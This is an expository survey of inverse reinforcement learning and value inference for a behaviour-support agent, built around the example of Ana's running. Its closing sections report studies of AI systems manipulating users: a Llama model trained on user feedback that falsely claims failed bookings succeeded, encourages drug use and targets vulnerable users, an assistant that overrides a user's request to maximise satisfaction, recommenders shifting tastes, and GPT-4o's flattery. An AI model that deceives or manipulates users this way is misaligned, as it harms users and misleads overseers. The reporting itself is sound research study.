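In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to avoid specifying people's biases by hand. A neural network would learn how people plan, and the algorithm would use that learned planner to infer what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators that moved around small grids in search of rewarding squares. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The researchers also tested a noisy version of each.

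To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two further assumptions: either the algorithm knows what she wants in some of the tasks, or she is close to optimal. They built in the second assumption by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner. They measured success by how much true reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve kinds of demonstrator:

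| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| She is optimal | 67.0% |
| She is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Without an assumption connecting wants to actions, the algorithm inferred almost worthless rewards, yet this version predicted behaviour best. In new grids it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal. Similarly, an agent that forecasts Ana's evenings very accurately may have learned nothing about what she wants.

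Learning the planner also lost some reward, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact model of optimal planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the planner learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended a compromise between learning everything and specifying everything. But by their own figures, the exact model recovered only 8.7% when the demonstrator chose noisily, so its precision was useful only when its assumption was right.

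Neither extra assumption suits Ana well. The first requires tasks in which somebody already knows what she wants. The second, that her choices are close to optimal, favours the explanation that she dislikes running, because that would make her 15 evenings at home good choices.

### When lapses are informative

If the designer does know the bias, a person's mistakes can reveal more about what they value than perfect choices would. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. In small random environments, all of them except loss aversion could make behaviour more informative about the person's rewards than rational behaviour was, provided that the algorithm knew the type and degree of the bias.

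Their driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about that preference from her driving. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed tries to overtake by going off the road. With four possible sets of preferences, watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the uncertainty about which set she had, while watching the far-sighted driver removed almost none.

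The same could happen with Ana. Suppose that a run takes her 4 units of effort on a calm evening and 6 on a windy one, and brings a later benefit of 10. Without present bias, she would run on both kinds of evening, and the agent would learn only that the benefit is more than 6. If b is 0.5, she values the benefit at 5 when she decides, so she runs on calm evenings and stays in on windy ones. An agent that knows b can then work out that the benefit is between 8 and 12, while one that doesn't know b learns only that b times the benefit is between 4 and 6.

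When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as noisily rational, the inference could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. The agent that ended the month at 220 to 1 against Ana's wish to run may likewise have done worse than if it had kept trusting her original request. But assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, often gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality, and modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness also helped. The people in these experiments were simulated, each with a single bias, whereas a real person has several at once and nobody knows her true rewards.

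### Differences between rewards that never matter

Later theorists have asked how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The answer depends first on which differences between reward functions are harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three kinds of change.

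The simplest way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose Ana's discount rate is 0.98 per step, and a reward function gives her 98 extra points for putting on her running shoes, then takes away 100 at the next step. Discounted by one step, the loss is also worth 98, so the extra rewards never affect what she should do. In general, shaping adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ gives each situation any number the designer chooses. Here Φ is 100 when her shoes are on and 0 otherwise.

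The third change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If it rains on half of Ana's runs, a reward of 4 for a dry run and 0 for a wet one averages the same as a reward of 2 for every run. If she decides whether to run before she knows the weather, both reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

If Ana were noisily rational, and the agent knew her discount rate and the probable results of her actions, it could learn her reward function from unlimited data, except for harmless differences of these kinds. If the agent instead assumed that she always acts optimally, it would learn less, because optimal behaviour shows which action is best but not how the others compare.

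These differences may start to matter when circumstances change. Suppose staying in is worth 1 and Ana moves to a town where it rains on 90% of her runs. Under the first reward function a run is now worth 0.4 and she should stay in, while under the second it is still worth 2. Skalse and Abate show that a reward learned with any of the standard behavioural models may not carry over to an environment that works differently, even if the model is correct. This weakens the usual argument for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour. Their later paper cites combining observations from several environments as a partial remedy. If the agent had also watched Ana in a dry climate, it could have told the two reward functions apart.

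### How small errors become large ones

A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error, but some errors in a noisy-rational model do no damage. If a person is noisily rational, misjudging how noisy she is doesn't change the inferred order of policies. If the agent only needs to know which policy is best, the model can be much further off, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. That may be true of taxi drivers, but if present bias explains Ana's behaviour, it is false of her, because she takes the worse action three times out of four. The condition therefore fails for the people who most need a behaviour support agent.

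Errors about the discount rate are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one. They measure the distance between reward functions from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount rate, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards will be below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of errors about how actions lead to results.

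The running shoes show how this can happen. The bonus of 98 and the later loss of 100 cancel at a discount rate of 0.98. If Ana's true rate is 0.99, the loss counts as 99, and putting on her shoes leaves her 1 point worse off. If the bonus and loss were ten times larger, she would be 10 points worse off, more than a run is worth to her under any of the explanations so far. An algorithm that assumes 0.98 can't rule out this reward function from her behaviour, because at that rate the extra rewards seem to make no difference.

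A sensible algorithm would probably never choose such an odd reward function, since most methods favour small or simple rewards. The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often it will occur. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still included. Chan and colleagues' simulations, in which roughly correct models often did well, are consistent with this.

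The 2024 paper also proves that tiny differences in observed behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. Some of these cases hardly matter. If a run is worth 0.01 more to Ana than staying in, the noisy-rational model predicts that she will run on 50.25% of evenings, and if it is worth 0.01 less, on 49.75%. An agent that confused the two would rank her options in the wrong order, but she would lose very little. Cases that involve things she never does are more worrying. If Ana never runs on a sprained ankle or an icy road, her record would look the same whether the ankle was slightly worse for her than the road or far worse, and an agent might one day have to choose between them.

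Skalse and Abate leave open whether their result about discount rates also applies to hyperbolic discounting, so the result doesn't show how fragile a model like the one Evans and colleagues used would be. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining IRL with other sources of data.

Large language models, which have become available since Armstrong and Mindermann's 2017 paper, have learned from a vast number of people's explanations of why others fail to do what they intended. A designer could use one to supply the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for, but these would include whatever errors people make in judging each other. The designer could also use it to generate possible explanations for Ana's behaviour, such as that she is tired or busy, but would need more information about her to tell which is right.

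### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The information that would help most is about Ana's circumstances and about choices she makes at other times. If we make ordinary assumptions about people, the three explanations predict different results:

| Evidence | She dislikes running | Present bias | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her calendar | She was free on the 15 skipped evenings | She was free on them | She was at work on them |
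| Booking next week's runs on Sunday, with no penalty | She books few | She books most of them and cancels late | She books her free evenings and goes |
| An optional deposit that she loses if she skips | She declines | She accepts if she expects to lapse | She has little use for it |
| Two weeks' holiday at home | She runs as rarely as before | She runs as rarely as before | She runs on almost every evening |
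| An extra reward of 2 units during each run | She runs on 71% of evenings | 71% | 25% |
| The same reward a month after each run | 71% | 48% | 25% |

The calendar is opportunity data, a record of what a person was able to do. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that wrong assumptions about someone's options can lead to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward. If Ana worked on the 15 blank evenings, she ran on all five evenings when she had the choice. The noisy-rational model then has no finite best estimate. A common correction adds half an observation to each side and gives ln(5.5/0.5), or about +2.4, compared with −1.1 from the full log.

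Accepting the deposit is like the sophisticated walker's detour. Someone who expects to do what she plans gains nothing from a penalty for failing, so if Ana accepts one, that is good evidence that she wants to run and doubts that she will. Declining is much weaker evidence of what she wants, because she may dislike running, or she may be naive in Evans and colleagues' sense and believe that next week will be different.

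The last two rows separate present bias from dislike because the bias shrinks only the delayed reward. An immediate reward would help Ana equally under both explanations, so an agent that learned only that she runs more when a friend comes along could not tell which was true. Comparing immediate and delayed rewards is also slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 71% and 48% at the usual level of significance, the agent would need about 65 evenings with each kind of reward, or half a year of weekdays in total. By then, how much she values running may have changed. Checking her calendar takes a minute, and having her book runs in advance on a few Sundays would probably show whether she runs on the evenings she planned to.

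## Goals and values that single actions do not show

Suppose the agent concludes from Ana's calendar and Sunday bookings that she really wants to run. It still doesn't know why. She went on all five of her runs with a friend, Leila, so she might run to get fit or to see Leila, and the runs don't show which. This evening a thunderstorm makes running impossible. The agent should offer Ana an indoor session if she runs to get fit, but suggest that she and Leila meet for coffee if she runs to see her friend.

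### From movements to values

We can correctly describe Ana's run in several ways. She is putting one foot in front of the other (a movement), running round the park (an action), getting fitter (a goal) and looking after her health (a value). Each description after the first gives the reason for the one before it.

The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory in the 1980s to explain which of these descriptions people have in mind when they act. According to the theory, people think about an action's purpose while it goes smoothly and about its details when it gets difficult. An experienced runner thinks of a run as keeping fit, while a beginner halfway up a hill thinks about breathing. If this is right, Ana may think least about her goals when she finds running hardest.

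Values are useful to an agent because they apply to many activities and change slowly. The best-known list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 described ten basic values, including security, achievement, hedonism and benevolence. People rank these values differently. The list does not include health or companionship by name, so the designer of an exercise agent has to decide where they belong or draw up a more specific list.

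### Why actions are weak evidence of goals

The same action can serve different goals. Tielman, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff call an action ambiguous if it can occur in different activities (*What Can I Do to Help You?*). Someone who fetches her bicycle keys may be about to cycle to work, or she may be tidying up. The same action can also serve different values. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that suggests cycling to work for health to a user who cycles for the environment. The advice suits him only because both reasons happen to favour cycling. If his town introduced electric buses, he might happily take one, but the agent would keep telling him to cycle.

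Many actions can also serve the same goal. A person who wants to live more sustainably might take shorter showers or eat less meat. If Ana wants to get fit and begins cycling to work, she may run less and still get closer to her goal. An agent that looks only at her runs would infer she was failing.

A value that someone has never acted on does not show in their behaviour. Perhaps Ana would love to run for charity, but there has never been a race near her. Her evenings would look the same if she had no such wish.

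### Inferring goals from the record

Bayesian goal inference applies Bayes' theorem to a list of possible goals. In the taxi experiment, these were the drivers' possible destinations, which could come from the street map. No comparable source lists Ana's possible reasons for running.

Suppose a designer lists two possible goals for Ana's running, fitness and company, and considers them equally likely. Leila has joined her on every run so far. Both goals predict those runs equally well, so the odds stay even. Then Leila cancels on a dry evening. The designer estimates that Ana would go alone 20% of the time if she runs for fitness and 2% of the time if she runs for company. If Ana goes, the probability of fitness rises to 91%. If she stays in, it falls only to 45%, because she would probably stay in under either goal. She would have to stay in on eleven such evenings before the probability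 of company reached 90%.

These figures depend entirely on the list and on the designer's two estimates. If Ana runs because it helps her sleep, but that goal isn't on the list, the method gives it no probability and picks whichever listed goal fits better.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favours allowing for people's mistakes with models of "resource rationality", which treat many apparent errors as a reasonable use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save people from having to plan. Researchers have used such models to infer goals even from plans that failed. The approach gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, so Ana's Sunday bookings would count for more than her collapse onto the sofa. That seems sensible, but it is another normative assumption that her behaviour can't confirm.

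Hierarchical IRL infers goals within a longer activity by dividing a record of behaviour into stretches, each with its own subgoal and reward function. A record of one of Ana's evenings might divide into getting changed, walking to the park to meet Leila, and running. Such methods need a detailed record and a set of candidate subgoals, or at least an assumption about what a subgoal looks like. They can show that getting changed is a step towards running, but not what running is a step towards if the record ends when she gets home.

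### Learning how much weight someone gives to each value

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to learn values themselves in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their method has two steps. First, an algorithm learns what each value means in practice. Experts compare pairs of action sequences on one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable and by how much. A neural network uses these comparisons to learn a separate reward function for each value. Second, the algorithm uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find the weights on these values that best explain one person's observed choices.

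In one example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted twice, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway, although it is slower. Anyone who assumed that she always follows her most important value would wrongly predict the city route.

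The method requires a lot in advance:

- a list of the values that matter in the situation
- expert comparisons for each value
- a shared understanding of what each value means
- people who choose rationally, by adding up their values with fixed weights that are never negative

Other needs and goals may only break ties. That rules out much of what happens on Ana's evenings, when tiredness often decides the matter.

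Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. In one simulation, a firefighter in a burning high-rise must balance professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. The method recovered the weights the firefighter gave these two values to within 0.002 and predicted over 99% of the firefighter's preferences between randomly chosen action sequences.

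The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm learned to choose the same routes as the drivers, but it didn't always find the right weights:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Weights learned | Preferences between random routes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
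| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability, but the algorithm gives it a weight of 0.148. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can explain the same routes. On average, this driver's routes score almost exactly the same on all three values as those of the driver in the last row, who cares about all three equally. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since the algorithm already had the drivers' complete policies rather than a sample of trips.

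The wrong weights do little harm as long as faster routes also use less fuel. If the city opened a road that was fast but used a lot of fuel, an agent with the learned weights might send the second driver on a slower route to save fuel that she doesn't care about. Ana's agent has the same problem. Running with Leila gives Ana both exercise and company, but the thunderstorm forces a choice between them.

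Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their results would carry over to real data. They have tried a similar method on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences. They also want to let the weights depend on the situation, since a driver may generally put efficiency first but put sustainability first in densely populated areas.

### Writing the values into the user model

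A designer can also write the values into the user model directly. In *What should I do?*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018) give each action a number for how much it promotes or demotes each value, and let circumstances change that number. For a man with a bad back, carrying an umbrella scores −1 on health. Rain adds 3, because he might catch a cold without the umbrella, so carrying it on a rainy day scores +2.

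The agent adds up an action's scores and turns the total into a rule. A positive total means the user should take the action, zero means they may, and a negative total means they shouldn't. A more specific rule overrides a general one, so "take the umbrella when it rains" overrides "don't take the umbrella".

The table below sketches a small model of this kind for Ana. The last two columns add weights for how much she cares about each value. The 2018 model leaves these out, but its designers suggest a weighted sum as one way to include them.

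| Action | Health | Company | Total if fitness matters most (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Total if company matters most (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with Leila, dry evening | +3 | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Run in a thunderstorm, without Leila | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Indoor session alone | +3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Coffee with Leila | 0 | +3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

A dry run with Leila is worth 3 for any weights that add up to 1, so the agent cannot learn the weights from such runs, however many it observes. It needs the weights to choose between offering the indoor session and the coffee, which tie at 3 without them.

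If the agent doesn't know the weights, it can offer both and see which one Ana picks. Under the noisy-rational model with β at 1, her choice changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of about 6. (The table leaves out effort. An indoor session takes more of it than a coffee does, so choosing the coffee is weaker evidence than this, because she may only be tired.)

A written model can include a value that Ana has never acted on, and she can read and correct the model. But someone has to supply the numbers for how each activity affects each value. Ten values and twenty activities require 200 numbers, before any adjustments for the weather or the time of day. Most can stay blank, since the model assumes that an action has no effect on a value unless someone has entered one. Ana would have to supply the important ones, for instance in conversation with the agent, and what she says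 about her values may not match how she later rates the agent's suggestions.

*Representing human habits* (Pasotti, van Riemsdijk and Jonker, 2016) works towards an agent that supports habits. Later work by Pasotti organised actions into hierarchies, which the 2018 model uses. *From Good Intentions to Behaviour Change* (Kließ, Stoelinga and van Riemsdijk, 2019) considers when someone has kept to a goal. Existing systems treat this as yes or no, but a person who plans to exercise three times a week and occasionally manages only two has not simply failed.

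The bicycle-key model includes the change a user wants, so the agent can work out what else would bring it about. Bob and Alice both want to cycle. Bob drives to work and his only alternative is cycling, so helping him stop driving would also get him cycling. Alice takes the bus and could either cycle or walk instead, so helping her give up the bus might not. The agent can work this out before either of them has changed anything, but only because they have told it what they want to change.

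### Are preferences too thin?

Some critics think the problem begins with representing what people value as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options without giving a reason for the ranking. Health, beauty and humour are "thick" concepts, which describe something as well as evaluating it. In a new situation, such as choosing between an indoor session and a coffee for Ana, an agent can't rely only on knowing that she prefers a run with Leila to an evening at home. It also needs to know why she prefers the run.

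Someone who favours reward functions can reply that these functions may include reasons too. In the table, health and company are features with weights, and the totals follow from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find much merit in this reply but don't think it is enough. Many values are hard to reduce to features that a system can observe. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it. A phone can detect twenty people near Ana in a gym, but that doesn't mean she has company.

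A standard reward function also scores each moment separately, which makes promises awkward to represent. Whether Ana should go running tonight may depend on what she promised Leila last week. The designer can add the promise to the description of the present situation, but only if he thinks of it beforehand.

A deeper objection, which Spizzirri makes to utility functions, is that some values are incommensurable (they have no common measure). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. One way to test this is to offer her a slightly higher income abroad, which would settle the matter if the options were equally good but leave her as torn as before if they are incommensurable.

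An agent can represent this with a list of numbers for each option, but not with a single number. Suppose the agent scores health and company separately for Ana, so the indoor session is (3, 0) and the coffee is (0, 3). Neither option is at least as good as the other on both values. That remains true if the coffee improves to (0, 3.1), whereas a sum with equal weights would then favour the coffee.

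Spizzirri argues that keeping the values separate only postpones the problem. When the agent has to act, it must weigh the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, and he thinks that asking about every decision doesn't scale. This is a serious difficulty for a system that moderates millions of posts, but much less so for an agent that has to ask Ana about a rainy evening a few times a month. Choosing arbitrarily isn't obviously a failure either. If neither option is better, the agent does not wrong her by suggesting one, provided she can turn it down.

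Defenders of reward functions can point out that people have to act too. Whatever Ana thinks about the nature of health and friendship, she does one thing or the other on a given evening, and a reward function can summarise how she usually makes such trade-offs. It is also compact enough to compute with, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept as an advantage. They regard learning rewards as suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Most people are probably willing to do this when choosing between exercise and coffee, but probably not when deciding whether to give up running to care for an ill parent. An agent that had learned its weights from ordinary evenings should not apply them to that decision.

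The critics' alternatives are less developed than their objections. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages: a person judges the options by each of her values, weighs those judgements against each other as far as she can, and then acts. An extension of IRL could in principle infer her values from her actions, but the researchers suspect that actions alone contain too little information. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which also argues for richer models of value, describes such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

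Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that large language models could supply some of what is missing, because they have learned how people use words like "healthy" and "helpful". A language model could probably fill in the health and company columns of Ana's table quite well, but not the weights, which depend on her own reasons for running.

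## When the agent's help changes what the user wants

Suppose the agent's help works. By July, Ana runs three evenings a week, enjoys it, and goes whether or not Leila can come. The weights that the agent learned in March are now wrong, partly because of its help. A fixed reward function always assigns the same value to running alone, but Ana values it differently in July than she did in March. The agent therefore needs a rule for deciding which of her judgements to use.

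If a user's preferences changed on their own, the agent could estimate them again every month. But an agent that can change them can satisfy the user either by helping her get what she wants or by leading her to want something easier to provide. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods still fail to account for such changes. They either adopt one fixed set of values or, in personalised assistants, take the user's present inferred preferences as the target.

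### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed reward function with one that can change. (Russell is among them, so this criticism comes from inside the value-learning programme.) Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- the states of the world
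- the person's possible "cognitive states", written θ, which cover her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what happens
- the agent's actions
- the probability of each next state of the world and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the agent's action
- a reward function R_θ for every cognitive state

In a DR-MDP, the same step can have a different reward for each cognitive state, rather than the single reward it would have in an ordinary MDP. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

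A designer might try to avoid this by treating Ana's mood as part of the state of the world, so that one reward function covers her both when she is tired and when she is rested. The designer would still have to decide whether to judge a reminder sent on a tired evening by what Ana wants when tired or by what she wants when rested.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both requests.

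In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though when she first asked for help she might have been horrified by this outcome.

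### When influence pays

A small numerical example shows why an agent would do this. Bob is not a conspiracy theorist and doesn't want to become one. At each step, the agent can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his usual state. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

| | Agent shows conspiracy content | Agent does nothing |
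|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the agent maximises real-time reward, the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Influencing him yields −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Leaving him alone yields 10H. Over two steps, leaving him alone yields more, 20 compared with 0. Over three steps, influencing him yields more, 100 compared with 30, and over twenty steps it yields 1,800 compared with 200. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to influence him every time.

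Someone who believes in real-time reward could accept this result because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more from conspiracy theories than he loses. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up satisfaction over time and compare Bob's ratings before his wants change with his ratings afterward. If the earlier Bob knew how the agent would do the sum, he could make his objection ten times as large, and the later Bob could raise his own rating to match.

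They also prove a more general result about when a single action permanently changes the person's reward function. If the change lets her reach a higher average satisfaction than she could without it, an agent that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Shortening the agent's horizon prevents some of this influence. With Bob, an agent that plans only two steps ahead does nothing. But an agent with a short horizon can also miss the later harm its influence does. Clickbait makes a recommender system's users more satisfied now but less satisfied later, because they stop trusting its recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem. An agent that considers only tonight's rating has a similar reason to tell Ana that she has earned a rest.

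### The same numbers for a personal trainer

The paper's appendix contains the most important example for behaviour support. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which will leave her energised, or do nothing. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

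These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two cases have the same structure, so any general rule that has the agent nudge Diana to exercise will also have it turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would judge the cases differently because they know things about exercise and conspiracy theories that the numbers don't include.

Diana's preferences may not have changed at all, since tiredness or present bias could produce the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether such passing states should count as changes in reward. But current methods can't reliably distinguish these states from real changes in preference, so a designer who sees Diana's ratings change has to decide how to respond without being sure of the cause.

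### Reward lock-in

One remedy is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, so that the agent gains nothing by changing them. This works for Bob if the agent meets him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it meets him afterwards, its best policy by this standard is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to convert him again if he drifts back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the reward function from time to time may not help, because a person whom the agent has kept in one state may keep asking to stay in it.

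Lock-in prevents an agent from supporting change. If the trainer locks in Diana's preferences when she is tired, it never nudges her. If Ana's agent fixes her preferences after her first 20 evenings, when it estimated the value of a run at −1.1, it will still count every run as a loss in July. Fixing them from her sign-up request instead would avoid that mistake, but the agent would keep pressing her to run after she had happily taken up swimming.

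Lock-in can also give an agent a reason to stop people from trying things. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player either puts onions into pots or carries plates of finished soup, and comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Her liking for onions, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and each onion she puts in moves it halfway to 1. If she starts at 0, one onion takes her to 0.5, and she then wants to add more. A robot serving her initial preferences would block her way to the pots, even when another onion would improve the team's score. A robot maximising real-time reward would block the plates instead, because a player who likes onions has more to enjoy when every soup takes three onions but only one plate.

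Serving a person's original preferences can make them miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He hates it, but the agent keeps him writing because his earlier self would have approved.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. The last column shows what an agent following each rule would do if Bob were not yet a conspiracy theorist and Diana were still tired.

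| Notion | The agent's actions are good if they suit | Main failure | Bob and Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | what the person wants at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy | Influences both |
| Final reward | what she wants at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing | Influences both |
| Initial reward | what she wanted at the start | Lock-in, or a life like Derek's | Leaves both alone |
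| Natural shifts reward | what she would have wanted at each moment without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on those wants, and Derek still becomes a poet | Leaves both alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | what she wants at each moment, provided that her wants develop as they would have without the agent | Often nothing is left for the agent to do | Leaves both alone |
| Myopic reward | what she wants now, ignoring later steps | Clickbait, and less capable agents | Leaves both alone |
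| Privileged reward | one set of wants that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | every set of wants she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies | Leaves both alone |

ParetoUD, the most cautious rule, stands for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no active agent. Among those policies, the agent picks one where no other would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. A nudge makes tired Diana worse off by her own judgment, so it doesn't qualify. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that an agent following this rule would probably do nothing in most real situations.

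None of the other general rules distinguishes Bob from Diana either. A designer can distinguish them by choosing a privileged reward function for each, but that requires deciding beforehand which version of each person is right. More data or better algorithms wouldn't remove this decision, because the analysis already assumes that the agent knows every reward function and how each action changes it. Once designers have chosen a rule, they can rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP and solve it in the usual way.

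The result is most discouraging for a system like a social media feed, which could influence its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. A behaviour support agent has a narrower job and an extra piece of evidence, the user's request for help. If Diana installed the trainer and asked it to get her off the couch, that is a reason to treat her differently from Bob. The DR-MDP as written leaves this fact out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a fuller model could include such facts, but they doubt that designers could collect everything that matters. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should take priority.

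### Do systems learn to influence people?

The early evidence came from simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes lay along a single line and moved as they consumed content. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed their tastes towards one spot. One that maximised only immediate engagement did the same, but less strongly. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

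The researchers treated this last drift as a "natural" baseline and scored each recommender on engagement and on how far it pulled people from the baseline. The long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts. The simulated users' preferences changed according to a rule taken from earlier work, so the experiment shows what would happen if people changed in that way. According to the paper, the degree of manipulative influence in practice had "yet to be measured".

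In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small, already safety-trained Llama model and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. When users felt tempted by drugs or violence, it learned to encourage them.

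In another test, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This test is the most like the second Alice, because the model changed what users decided to do. Williams and colleagues concede that the test's set-up is unrealistic. In most of the other tests, the model exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see.

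The model also learned to target particular users. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave that encouragement to them and behaved properly with the rest, so an average over all conversations would have looked fine. The researchers had made this easier by including background information that described the vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent. Real users don't come with such labels, but a behaviour support agent may well record in its user model that Ana gives in easily when she is tired. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

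Later work gives reasons to take the danger seriously, but also to doubt the simulations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that misalignment also emerges when language models compete for audiences. But *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic, less natural and less varied than real ones. A model trained on their ratings may therefore learn tricks that would work less well on people. The GPT-4o episode is the closest case in a real product, although OpenAI could say only that users' ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

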